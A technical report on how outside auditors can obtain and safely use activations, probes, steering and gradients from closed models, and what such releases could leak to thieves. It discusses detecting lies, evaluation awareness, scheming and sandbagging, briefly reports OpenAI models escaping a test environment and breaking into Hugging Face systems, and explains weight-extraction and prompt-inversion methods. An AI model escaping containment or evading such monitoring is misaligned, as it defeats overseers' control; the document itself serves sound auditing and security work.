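The best layer varies between models, so it makes sense to ask for every layer on a small sample first. For the illustrative model, one average per reply at each of the 100 layers comes to about 330 MB for 100 replies. The auditor fits a probe to each layer, picks one or two layers whose probes do well on replies held back from training, and requests activations for the remaining transcripts at those layers only. With so few examples, small differences between neighbouring layers are probably noise.

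Bucknall and Trager noted in 2023 that a researcher can train a probe without seeing the activation values. The auditor supplies transcripts, labels and training code, and gets back scores for the test transcripts. The lie probes had between 1,200 and 30,000 parameters, so an ordinary laptop could train them.

### Autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder is much harder to request, because both of its halves start as copies of the model under test, the second one cut off at the chosen layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began by cutting snippets of text at random points and having Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each one. They trained the two halves on pairs of a summary and the activation at the snippet's last token, then improved the match between original and rebuilt activations by reinforcement learning. They measured that match by the fraction of variance explained:

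FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, h̄ is the average activation, and E is the mean over many examples. A score of 0 means the rebuilt activations are no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means they are perfect. Their autoencoders scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning.

An outside auditor cannot train this kind of autoencoder from exported activations alone. So the practical request is for the developer to run an existing one on the auditor's transcripts and return the descriptions, the layer used, and the FVE.

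Auditors who want their own tool can instead train a separate model to explain the target's activations, as *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) does, which requires no copy of the target. Its default experiment used a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to explain activations from layer 27 of the open model Llama 3.1 8B. Training used between 200,000 and 951,000 question-answer pairs. At one activation per pair, 951,000 pairs would require about 31 GB of activations from the illustrative model. A sparse autoencoder can also be trained without a copy of the target, and it too needs raw activations in bulk. With either option, the developer doesn't have to fine-tune its model for the auditor, but it must export raw activations, which are probably the data it least wants to share.

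A developer may not need a new autoencoder for each variant of a model. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models to hint at a secret word without ever saying it, and applied the existing autoencoders unchanged. At positions where different variants had read identical text, the autoencoders' descriptions named the variant's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another variant's word at most 2.8% of the time, so they must have drawn on the activations. But the fine-tuning was light and used small add-on sets of weights. An autoencoder may transfer less well to a checkpoint from much earlier in training.

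Descriptions also take a lot of computing. Each one runs to about 130 tokens, so describing every position in a million-token sample means generating 130 million tokens. Torrielli and colleagues found that on three of their four datasets, describing 5% of positions kept 95.8% of the success rate, where success meant getting at least one description of the threat. The best guide to which positions to pick was usually the structure of the chat, such as whose turn a token belongs to and how close it is to the start of the reply. An auditor can read this structure from the transcript and list the positions in the request. However, their selection method learned from labelled descriptions in datasets where the threat always appeared in the same part of the conversation, so for a new kind of threat, the auditor should first ask for descriptions of every position in a few transcripts.

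### Steering and swapping

A request for steering has to cover both read access, to find a direction, and write access, to add it during a run. The write access can be very narrow. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", which the model would normally complete with "rabbit". They took the autoencoder's description at the line break, changed its references from rabbits to mice, and converted both versions back into activations. They then added the difference Δ at that single token and layer, scaled to the size of the activation already there:

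h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

When α was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though steering succeeded only about half the time. A request should therefore state how α is scaled, ask for a range of values, and allow for many samples at each one.

Steering barely slows the model down. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (2026) explains that steering takes only simple arithmetic on activations the model already computes, with no extra passes or gradients. The main effort goes into finding what to steer beforehand and adding steering as a feature.

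It is harder to know whether steering did what the auditor intended. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to write Python type hints (notes in code about what kind of data a function takes) during evaluations but not in deployment. The hints gave the researchers a visible sign of whether steering had suppressed the model's recognition of the test. A closed model is unlikely to have such a marker, so the auditor should ask to steer along unrelated directions as a control, and to see the raw chain of thought to check whether the model still writes about being tested. If steering makes the model more willing to help with misuse, the developer's safety filters may block the replies the auditor wants to see, so the auditor should also ask for those filters to be turned off or their decisions logged.

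Activation patching swaps activations between runs to locate where in the network a difference in behaviour arises. The auditor writes two prompts, A and B, that differ in one respect, for example whether they mention an evaluation. The software runs prompt A and saves its activations, then runs prompt B with one activation replaced by its counterpart from A. If the output moves towards what A produced, that layer and token carried the relevant information. In the illustrative model, a full map of a 50-token prompt takes 100 × 50 = 5,000 runs, one for each layer and token, and produces 5,000 numbers, or 20 kB. The prompts have to line up token for token, so the auditor needs the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens.

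One researcher whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed thought outsiders could build such maps without seeing the underlying values. Another objected that even this would reveal the number and sizes of the model's components. Both can be right, since a map with one row per layer shows how many layers the model has even if the values are hidden.

### Gradients

An auditor requesting gradients should specify whether they are for the weights or for activations, because the sizes differ greatly. Each layer of a standard transformer has roughly 12 times the square of the model's width in weights, so the illustrative model has about 320 billion weights in total. A single gradient for all of them would take up more than 600 GB. The gradient for one activation is the same size as the activation, 33 kB.

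The smaller kind can replace most of the runs in a patching experiment. Let m be the output of interest, such as the score of a particular token, and let h_A and h_B be the activations at the same position in the two runs. Then the effect of a swap is approximately

(h_A − h_B) · ∂m/∂h_B

One backward pass through the network gives this gradient for every layer and token at once, so three passes (two forward and one backward) can approximate the results of 5,000 runs. The approximation is less accurate when the two activations are far apart, so the auditor should confirm the largest effects with real swaps. The developer can do the multiplication and return only the products.

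For an attack on the prompt's wording, the developer's software can return a short ranked list of substitutions for each position. The auditor tries the best candidates and repeats the process, often hundreds of times. The model's outer filters need to be off during the test, or the result will mix the model's own weaknesses with those of the filters. The software that serves models to customers usually cannot run the backward pass that computes gradients, so providing them may take more engineering work than any other item in the request.

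### Checkpoints

Some faults can be easier to see partway through training than at the end. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that signs of scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while covertly pursuing another goal, can increase during training and then disappear from the written reasoning. In one example from the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late checkpoint of the same reinforcement learning run. Those figures came from what the model wrote, so an auditor could repeat the comparison using the chain of thought from both checkpoints, without activations. Activations become useful if the model later mentions being tested less often and the auditor wants to know whether it also recognizes tests less often.

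For that comparison, the developer has to run the same text, in the same chat format, through each checkpoint. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* compares models with their fine-tuned versions by subtracting their activations at a single layer. This method assumes that both versions encode ideas in much the same way, which is reasonable after light fine-tuning but doubtful for checkpoints months apart. It is safer to train, or at least recheck, the probe on each checkpoint and compare the scores.

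Activations may still not explain a change. Early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or other languages. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. Anthropic's staff used that clue to search the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language. An outside auditor with access only to activations could have formed a plausible theory but not confirmed it, so a request for checkpoints should also ask for a way to search the training data.

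### Two published specifications

An auditor can also start from a published list. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues divided access into three parts (access to the model, information about it, and time) and combined them into three levels meant to match the standards in the EU's code of practice. In May, Apollo Research and AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, published recommendations for evaluations of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control.

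| | Charnock and colleagues | Apollo Research and AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | Level 1 | Minimum |
| Variant with reduced safeguards | Level 1 | Minimum |
| Earlier checkpoints | Level 1 | Not listed |
| Fine-tuning | Level 2; with a custom measure of error, level 3 | Minimum |
| Reading activations | Level 3 | Minimum |
| Changing activations | Level 3 | If the developer does so in its own safety tests |
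| Gradients | Level 3 | Only if the developer's own evaluators relied on them |
| Time | At least 20 business days; more at level 3 | Not specified |
| Layers, tokens and form of results | Not specified | Not specified |

None of the January levels suits many activation tests. Charnock and colleagues describe level 2 as grey-box access and count limited access to activations as grey-box, but they don't list activations under level 2. They list them only under level 3, as "full access" along with gradients. An auditor who wants 4 MB of probe scores therefore has to ask for the same level as one who wants to read and change everything. Developers are likely to refuse, since Charnock and colleagues present level 2 as clearly feasible and level 3 as experimental. They also report that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. An auditor can avoid the problem by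 asking for level 2 plus a named test.

Charnock and colleagues suggest level 3 access for models with large jumps in capability when the release decision depends on the evaluation, but leave the exact conditions for deeper access to future work. Apollo Research and AVERI argue that developers should provide activations by default wherever someone can reasonably suspect or hypothesise sandbagging or evaluation awareness. They also argue that evaluators must now assume evaluation awareness is always present, so in practice this condition would always be met. A developer could fairly object that this amounts to a blanket demand for activations.

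Their most useful proposal is parity with the developer's internal evaluators, which means outsiders get functionally equivalent access unless the developer demonstrates that it is unnecessary or that an alternative would serve as well. It is hard for a company to call a test too immature for outsiders when it has published its own results from the same test. But outsiders can claim parity only if they know what the internal team used, so an access request should begin by asking for a list of what that team used. Parity also gives outsiders no claim to a method that the developer has never tried. This matters a great deal for steering, because the recommendation applies only to developers that already steer their models in safety tests.

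The phrase "functionally equivalent" could also cause disputes, because a steerable endpoint might let auditors supply their own directions or might offer only a switch that turns down the developer's measure of test recognition. With only the switch, auditors could repeat the developer's experiment but not find out whether the developer had chosen a poor direction. The September paper by Charnock and colleagues proposes a broader version of parity for auditors who work inside the company. These auditors would have the same access as staff doing similar risk assessments or senior alignment researchers, and the developer would have to give a specific reason for withholding anything else they requested.

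Developers offer less. Brundage and colleagues described grey-box and white-box access as highly limited at the end of 2025. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published nine days after the Apollo Research and AVERI recommendations, promises evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from its models. It also promises reasoning traces and "other intermediate artifacts" where an assessment of deception, sandbagging or evaluation awareness needs them, but it does not mention activations.

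### Time, computing power and engineering help

Access is of little use without enough time to run the tests. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum post, reports that Apollo Research received early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 and saw so much evaluation awareness that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun failed tests. Activation tests need extra time because auditors must label examples, choose a layer and check the probe before they get any real results.

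The request should fix the checkpoint, system prompt and numerical precision for the whole period of access, because a probe can stop working without warning if the developer substitutes a newer checkpoint. Charnock and colleagues point out that the model may also change considerably in the weeks before release. The auditor should reserve a day or two to repeat the main measurements on the public version.

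Computing budgets are easy to underestimate. Suppose an auditor steers along three directions at two strengths each, with a matching control for each run and one run without steering. The whole behavioural test must then be run 13 times, so if it normally takes 10 million tokens, it will take 130 million. Cutting the budget can change the result. OpenAI cites a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at 100 million.

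An access request should say who pays for computing, what the rate limits are, and what happens if the work overruns. Even reading text can take more time and money than planned. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate but could not query the model involved. According to the September paper by Charnock and colleagues, the visit grew from two planned days to six, and the AI-assisted analysis of about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries used roughly $400,000 in API credits.

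The developer's engineers need to add code that captures or changes activations. They also need to tell the auditor how they number the layers, where in each layer the code reads activations, and how the chat format marks each turn. If the code reads from a slightly different point than the one the probe was trained on, the probe will still return scores, but they may be meaningless. Charnock and colleagues recommend a dedicated liaison to coordinate the evaluation. For activation tests, the auditor should also ask for a named engineer who can change the code.

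Checkpoints are one of the easier items for the developer to provide, because it can offer them through the same kind of interface as its released models and the tests can run while training continues. If the developer is reluctant to give this access, the September paper suggests starting with tests that the evaluator writes and the developer runs on its own checkpoints. In either case, the agreed testing period should begin only after the developer's system has returned correct results for a few trial transcripts, so that fixing the software does not use up testing time.

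## Working out what the released activations could give away

Before agreeing to an access request, the developer's security staff need to know what else the auditor, or a thief who has broken into the auditor's computers, could work out from the same data. Activations could help either of them rebuild some of the weights, learn the architecture, train an imitation of the model or read private text. These take very different amounts of data, and a precaution against one may not prevent another. Suppose again that the model has 100 layers, activations of 16,384 numbers at 2 bytes each, and about 320 billion weights.

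### Solving for a matrix of weights

Much of a transformer's work consists of multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix of weights W, a step known as a linear layer. Put the inputs for many tokens side by side as the columns of X, and the outputs as the columns of Y:

Y = WX

Someone who knows X and Y can treat W as the unknown. Each token supplies one equation for each row of W, and each row has as many unknowns as the input has numbers. With as many independent tokens as the input is wide, the solution is exact:

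W = YX⁻¹

For a square matrix of width 16,384, that takes 16,384 tokens, or about 33 replies of 500 tokens. The paired activations take up

2 × 16,384 × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.1 GB

In practice, solving for the matrix would take more tokens than the minimum, because rounding adds errors and similar tokens add little new information. But 100 transcripts, the smallest set Goyal and colleagues used for lie detection, come to about 50,000 tokens, three times the minimum. A token quota low enough to protect the matrix would also prevent the audit, so the developer has to protect the matrix by choosing which activations to release.

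One such matrix holds 268 million weights, about one part in 1,200 of the model. The usual activations, the running totals that leave each layer, do not reveal it. Between one layer's total and the next, attention mixes information from different tokens, and the second step applies a nonlinear function between two matrices. This makes the equations for the weights nonlinear, so the method fails. The method would work if the developer also exported the input and output of a single matrix inside a layer, so auditors should not request those without a good reason.

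The model's output step is an exception. The model rescales the final activation and multiplies it by one matrix to get the logits, so an auditor who receives both the final activations and the full logits can solve for that matrix. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the matrix would hold 1.6 billion weights, or 0.5% of the model. This matters because the layer closest to the output was also the most useful for detecting lies. To protect the matrix, the developer can release only one of the two, that layer's activations or the full logits, or it can release activations from a few layers earlier instead.

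With activations from one middle layer, the auditor knows the text that went in and the numbers that came out, but many unknown nonlinear layers lie between them. Releasing all the layers is much riskier, because it shows what went into each layer and what came out. Each token then yields 1.6 million numbers, so the number of tokens needed to match the number of weights is

320 billion / (100 × 16,384) ≈ 200,000

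A large audit could exceed that several times. But having enough numbers does not make the equations solvable. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026), a study of recovering networks from their outputs, notes that numerical outputs do not turn recovery of a deep network into an ordinary linear problem. Several stages of its method needed gradients, hidden activations and the true weights of earlier layers. An ordinary customer has none of these, but an auditor with deep access might have the gradients and hidden activations.

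### Attacks on commercial models and on whole blocks

The best-known theft of weights from commercial models used only their public interfaces. The attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) works because a model computes a prompt's full list of logits, one for each vocabulary item, from a much shorter final activation. If someone collects the logits for more prompts, the number of linearly independent lists stops growing once it reaches the length of that activation, which is the model's width. The same data also gives the output matrix, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

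The interfaces showed only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but they let customers raise the score of any token. By raising a few tokens at a time, the researchers could reconstruct the full list of logits. For less than $20, they recovered the output matrices of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. Finding the width of one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost about $200, and they estimated that recovering its full matrix would cost under $2,000. OpenAI had given permission in advance and confirmed the results. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

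Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method past the last layer, because the rest of the model is nonlinear. They also listed what protected large models from older attacks on small networks. Customers can send only tokens, not arbitrary numbers. The models are far larger, their outputs have limited precision, and they use attention and smooth activation functions that those attacks could not handle.

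Two results from August 2026 weaken part of that list. Both concern the feed-forward block, the second step in each layer. Many recent models use a gated version:

y = Wₒ(σ(W_g x) ⊙ W_u x)

Here x is the block's input, y is its output, σ is a smooth curve, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, recovered close working copies of such blocks from small open models. They fed a block inputs that differed by tiny steps, measured how its output curved, and used the curvature to estimate the rows of W_g. They then compared the outputs for x and −x to work out the rest.

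With 64-bit arithmetic, the copies' median error was below 1%. When a Qwen block ran in 16-bit arithmetic, as deployed models commonly do, the median error was 4.6% and only about 2% of the recovered weights matched the originals exactly. The Qwen experiments took between 9.9 and 28.5 million queries to a block. Shi and Fu stress that this is not an attack through a model's public interface, because nobody has shown how to work out one block's output from the model's final output.

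Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, studied simpler blocks in small image-recognition models. With 8,193 queries, they recovered the directions of the first matrix's rows with an average alignment above 0.91, where 1 is perfect. Their method needs 2d² + 1 queries for a block of width d, or about 537 million at width 16,384. Adjusting the step size restored the average alignment to about 0.91 after rounding the outputs or adding noise had seemed to defeat the attack. A developer should therefore not rely on rounding or noise alone.

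Both attacks need inputs that the attacker chooses freely, and ordinary text doesn't supply inputs like x and −x. An auditor who only reads activations is therefore far from being able to carry out either attack, but one who can also write arbitrary values into one layer and read the raw result at the next is closer. The developer can keep the raw results private by returning only the replies and chain of thought from steered runs, which are all that most steering tests need.

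Research on other parts of the transformer is at an earlier stage. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies how to recover attention weights in a simplified setting and claims no immediate practical consequences. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that recovering all the weights of a billion-parameter model is impractical, but partial recovery can still help attackers or competitors.

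### Architecture

Anyone with the released files can read much of the model's architecture from them without solving equations. The length of a raw activation is the model's width, and a file with one entry per layer shows the depth. For a standard transformer, these two figures are enough to estimate the number of weights, and activations from a single token provide both.

Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer has several versions of its second step and a small router sends each token to a few of them. The running totals between layers do not list the router's choices, but records from inside a layer might. If they do, records from enough varied text would show roughly how many experts there are and what kind of text each one handles. The auditor rarely needs this information, so the developer can leave it out.

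Customers can already learn some of this. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of attacks on hosted models, describes how outputs can reveal a model's width and whether the developer has updated it. It also describes a tool that distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy after eight exchanges. The architecture of a new, unreleased model is more sensitive, since no customer has been able to study it. A developer that wants to hide the architecture can shorten the activations and give the chosen layer a code name. The auditor only needs to know that the layer stays the same throughout the audit.

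### Imitating the model

Distillation requires no access to activations. Any customer can collect a closed model's replies and train another model to reproduce them, although developers' terms usually forbid it. In January 2025, OpenAI said the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this with OpenAI's models. Developers have since reported very large distillation campaigns.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to the Taiwanese news site 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). The largest figure, 151 million exchanges in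 one Alibaba campaign, comes second-hand from ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). A joint US cybersecurity advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) makes a similar accusation against six companies and refers to billions of tokens since at least late 2024.

By comparison, the largest lie-detection set that Goyal and colleagues used has 3,000 transcripts per model. The 16 million exchanges are about 5,000 times as many, and the 151 million are about 50,000 times as many. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. A 99% cut to the largest campaign would still leave the distillers with 1.5 million exchanges, about 500 times as many as the audit.

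However, counting exchanges understates how much information activations contain. If an exchange averages 500 tokens, the text of 16 million exchanges takes up about 17 GB in compact form, while one layer's activations for just 3,000 replies of that length take up 49 GB. When engineers make a smaller version of their own model, they sometimes train it to match the larger model's hidden states as well as its outputs, because the hidden states provide a more detailed target for each token. A competitor could do the same with leaked activations, and might learn more from each transcript than it could from the text alone.

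The developer should consider what the transcripts contain as well as how many there are, because file size does not measure how useful the activations would be to a competitor. The lie-detection transcripts covered only a few hundred true-or-false statements, and their activations would teach a competitor little about programming or using tools, the abilities that the reported campaigns targeted. An audit of long programming tasks would be more valuable to a competitor, even with fewer transcripts. The argument that audits add little to the risk of distillation is based on their small volume and narrow content, not on a measurement of how much a competitor would gain from each activation.

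Distillers look for more than final answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes an effort to extract protected reasoning, the model's internal record of how it works through a task. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the model so that it reproduced the reasoning; they did not break into any database. An auditor who asks for the raw chain of thought is asking for the same material, which may be more useful to a competitor than activations because the competitor can train any model on text directly.

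### Recovering the text

If the auditor wrote the prompts and already has the replies, the activations reveal no private text. But raw activations can be as sensitive as the text they were computed from when the audit covers real users' conversations, or when the developer's confidential system prompt comes before the auditor's text.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost always produce different activations in standard transformers, and gives a method for recovering the exact prompt. The method requires the activations for every token at one layer. The first token's activation depends only on that token, so an attacker can run each candidate through the model and keep the one whose activation matches. The attacker then recovers each later token in the same way, using the tokens already found.

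The attacker therefore must be able to get activations for text of their own choosing. A thief with only a saved file could not use this method on a closed model, but an auditor whose interface returns activations for any text could. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, trying every token at each position in a 500-token conversation would take up to 50 million attempts. A quota would stop this search, though an attacker who could guess likely words would need far fewer attempts.

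In theory, the activation at the last token alone is enough to recover the whole prompt, but the study leaves an efficient method to future work. Averaging the activations over a reply also defeats the token-by-token method, but the average can still show what a conversation was about. A description from a natural language autoencoder can reveal the topic more directly.

Scores reveal much less, though how much depends on their number and precision. One 4-byte score per reply holds 32 bits, far too few to identify 500 tokens of unknown text. One such score per token gives 32 bits per token, and 17 bits are enough to distinguish 100,000 candidates. An attacker who could get equally precise scores for any candidate text might therefore be able to recover a conversation by the same process of elimination. Rounding each score to one of 16 levels would leave only 4 bits per token and make this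 much harder. Most audits would not need finer scores. The developer can avoid most of the problem by using invented conversations or removing personal details before the model processes the text.

### Disguising activations before release

A developer can also transform the activations before sending them. One option is to multiply each one by a secret invertible matrix T, so that the auditor receives h′ = Th instead of h. A linear probe loses nothing, because for every set of probe weights w there is a matching set w′ that gives the same score:

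w′ᵀh′ = wᵀh, where w′ᵀ = wᵀT⁻¹

But the disguise does not protect the weights. If the developer transforms the inputs of a weight matrix W with T₁ and its outputs with T₂, someone can still solve for T₂WT₁⁻¹, which does the same job on the disguised activations as W does on the original ones.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) avoids this weakness by changing the transformations over time. The method is for models whose layers run on different participants' computers. At each boundary between participants, the weights on one side are multiplied by a random matrix and those on the other side by its inverse, so the model's output stays the same. A participant who collects layers at different times gets layers that do not work together. On two small open models, 10,000 such changes had almost no effect on performance, and a change every 30 seconds added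 3% to response time. Training mismatched layers to work together took at least 60% as many tokens as training a model from scratch.

This protection is hard to apply to audits. A probe trained before a change would fail after it, so the auditor needs the transformation to stay fixed. Anyone who has activations for the same 16,384 independent tokens under two transformations can also use the same algebra as for W to solve for the change between them. An auditor who replays saved transcripts would have this data.

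*Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) takes a different approach and mixes the activations of different tokens:

U = AH

Each row of H is one token's activation, and A is the secret mixing matrix. In theory, many combinations of A and H could produce the same mixed output U. Because real text has structure that an attacker might learn, the study also tests the method against a trained transformer with about 60 million parameters. This kind of mixing suits a developer who wants to hide activations from the owner of the computer that processes them. It would defeat most audits, because an auditor using a probe has to know which token it is reading.

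Projection to fewer dimensions seems a better fit. The developer multiplies each activation by a matrix with, say, 256 rows, so the auditor receives 256 numbers instead of 16,384 and can't see the model's width. The lie probes worked well on averages compressed to that length. If the auditor had the full inputs to a weight matrix but only projected outputs, they could solve for 256 combinations of its 16,384 rows. If both inputs and outputs were projected, the inputs would no longer determine the outputs, and there would be no exact solution.

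The developer has to keep the same projection throughout the audit, because 64 independent projections of the same text would together reveal all 16,384 numbers. Interfaces that return only scores have the same problem. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, so an auditor who ran 16,384 linearly independent probes on one token could reconstruct its whole activation. To protect the activations, the developer therefore also has to limit how many different probes an auditor can run on the same text.

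### The developers' case

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives the fullest account of the security concerns. The project, which Google supported, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from AI companies. The paper rates the risks of different kinds of access as low, medium or high. Read access to a model's internals gets a high rating for model theft and accidental exposure. Write access gets the worst ratings overall, including high ratings for tampering with the model and bypassing its safeguards. Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical.

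Developers also have reason to fear what happens to data after it leaves their systems. In 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the full weights then appeared on a public file-sharing network. An honest auditor may still have weaker security than the developer. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) favours deeper access but warns that remote evaluations are vulnerable to model theft, including by nation-states.

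A developer also cannot undo a leak of activations. Even if it cancels the auditor's account, someone with the stolen file may find a way to exploit it years later. In 2024, for example, smooth activation functions helped protect large models, but by August 2026 researchers had recovered feed-forward blocks that use them, at least in isolation. Releases that are harmless separately may be dangerous together, such as when one audit receives the final activations and another receives the full logits for the same text. A developer that approves each request separately could miss this.

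Write access raises a separate concern about misuse. It can weaken a model's safeguards, so it needs controls at least as strict as those for a version of the model with reduced safeguards.

These are good reasons for caution, but they do not justify treating all access to internals alike. The high rating for theft applies to a category that includes both weights and activations, and the main danger listed there is direct copying of the weights. An auditor who receives activations from one layer cannot do that. The LLaMA leak also involved weights, which let anyone run the model, whereas a file of activations does not. The category for write access likewise combines steering, which affects only the run in which the auditor uses it, with permanent changes to the weights, such as hidden backdoors.

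Companies often volunteer for outside assessments, which Charnock and colleagues suggest is a sign that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the risks. But those assessments have mostly covered outputs, so this willingness is weak evidence that companies would benefit from sharing activations.

### How well supported the safeguards are

Some of the usual replies to developers' concerns are supported by experiments or simple algebra, and others are only plausible. None of the experiments tested a complete set of safeguards on a closed frontier model during an audit.

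| Safeguard | What it protects | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Release one layer only | Weights, depth | The algebra rules out the simple linear solution. That nobody could approximate the hidden layers by training is only argued. |
| Withhold either the final activations or the full logits | The output matrix | The algebra supports it. Carlini and colleagues recovered a version of the matrix from logits alone, so full logits need protection in any case. |
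| Project to a few dimensions | Weights, width | Goyal and colleagues measured how well probes work on compressed averages. The protection for weights follows from algebra, but the protection for text is only argued. |
| Limit the number of queries | Blocks, user text, capabilities | Shi and Fu measured how many queries their attack on blocks needed. The benefit against distillation is argued from volume. Quotas do not stop the linear solution, which needs too few tokens. |
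| Return scores only | Weights, architecture, user text | The number of bits sets a limit, but only if the developer also restricts the number of probes and the precision of the scores. |
| Round the numbers or add noise | Blocks | Hasan and Vassilev measured this and largely overcame it. |
| Apply a secret transformation | Weights | Long and colleagues measured it for models split between participants. Its value in audits is doubtful. |

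The format of the released activations can matter more than the size of the audit. In an audit of 3,000 replies of 500 tokens each, a developer that releases every layer for every token gives the auditor 4.9 TB of data, or more than seven numbers for each weight in the model. If it instead releases one average per reply from one layer, projected to 256 dimensions, the auditor receives 768,000 numbers, or fewer than three for every million weights. An auditor who needs detail at individual tokens can ask for one layer's full activations on ten replies, which is about 164 MB. Those replies contain 5,000 tokens, too few to solve for a full-width matrix even if the developer had exported both the matrix's inputs and outputs.

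## Testing through an interface that exposes activations

An auditor can read and change a model's activations without holding the weights if the developer's servers carry out the auditor's instructions and return the results. Researchers already work this way on open models, and two of their tools show what a developer would have to build for a closed one.

NNsight is a Python library for writing experiments on a model's internals. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service funded by the US National Science Foundation, runs those experiments on large open models at a supercomputing centre in Illinois. The UK AI Security Institute's vllm-lens lets users read and steer activations in vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models to many users at once.

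### One request from start to finish

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the illustrative model, which has 100 layers and activations of 16,384 numbers, recognises a certain prompt as a test. The auditor sends the prompt with an instruction to save the activations at layer 40. In vllm-lens, this instruction is one extra argument containing a list of layer numbers, according to PyPI's *vLLM-lens* page. To steer the model instead, the auditor sends a vector of about 33 kB and specifies the layer, the token positions and the strength.

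The server should first check that the auditor's agreement allows this operation at this layer. It then attaches a hook, a small piece of code that runs whenever a chosen part of the model finishes computing. When layer 40 finishes, the hook either copies the activation h or replaces it with h + αv before layer 41 receives it. The hook runs again for each new token of the reply.

The server is usually processing other people's requests at the same time. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* explains that serving software joins the tokens of many conversations into one long list to keep the processors busy. The hook therefore has to identify which activations belong to which request. According to *vLLM-Lens*, an introduction by the tool's makers, the hook uses vLLM's own records to find where each request starts and ends, and acts only on that slice. A mistake could send the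 auditor activations from a stranger's conversation, which would spoil the measurement and breach the stranger's privacy.

Large models also have to run across several processors. When the processors share the work of each layer, each one has the same activation at the end, so vllm-lens steers the activation on every processor but copies it from only one. It moves the copies to ordinary memory, compresses them without loss, and holds them until the reply is complete.

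With an open model, the server then sends the user whatever they asked for, but a closed model needs rules about what can leave the server. The server could shorten the activations or turn them into scores, round the results, count them against a quota and record what it releases.

### A language for experiments or a short list of commands

NNsight converts the auditor's code into a graph of operations instead of running it line by line. The server carries out these operations at the right moments as the model runs. For example, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, prompt Llama 3.1 8B with "The truth is the" and set three of the numbers inside one layer to 10, and the model continues with "lie". The graph for this experiment gets the layer's input, sets the three numbers, and saves the output. Users receive only the values they mark for saving. An experiment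 cannot use a later layer's activation to change an earlier layer in the same run, because the earlier layer has already finished.

The current version of *nnsight*, 0.8.4, dates from November 2026. Its PyPI page shows how to read attention patterns, compute gradients, and pass a middle layer's activation through the output step to see which token the model ranks highest at that layer. Adding "remote=True" sends the same experiment to NDIF, where anyone can register for a free key.

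vllm-lens can do much less. It reads and changes only the running totals between layers, and its documentation describes no way to compute gradients. Its makers accepted these limits in return for speed on very large models. They ran three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters, in under four and a half minutes on 16 processors. The size of frontier models is therefore not a serious obstacle.

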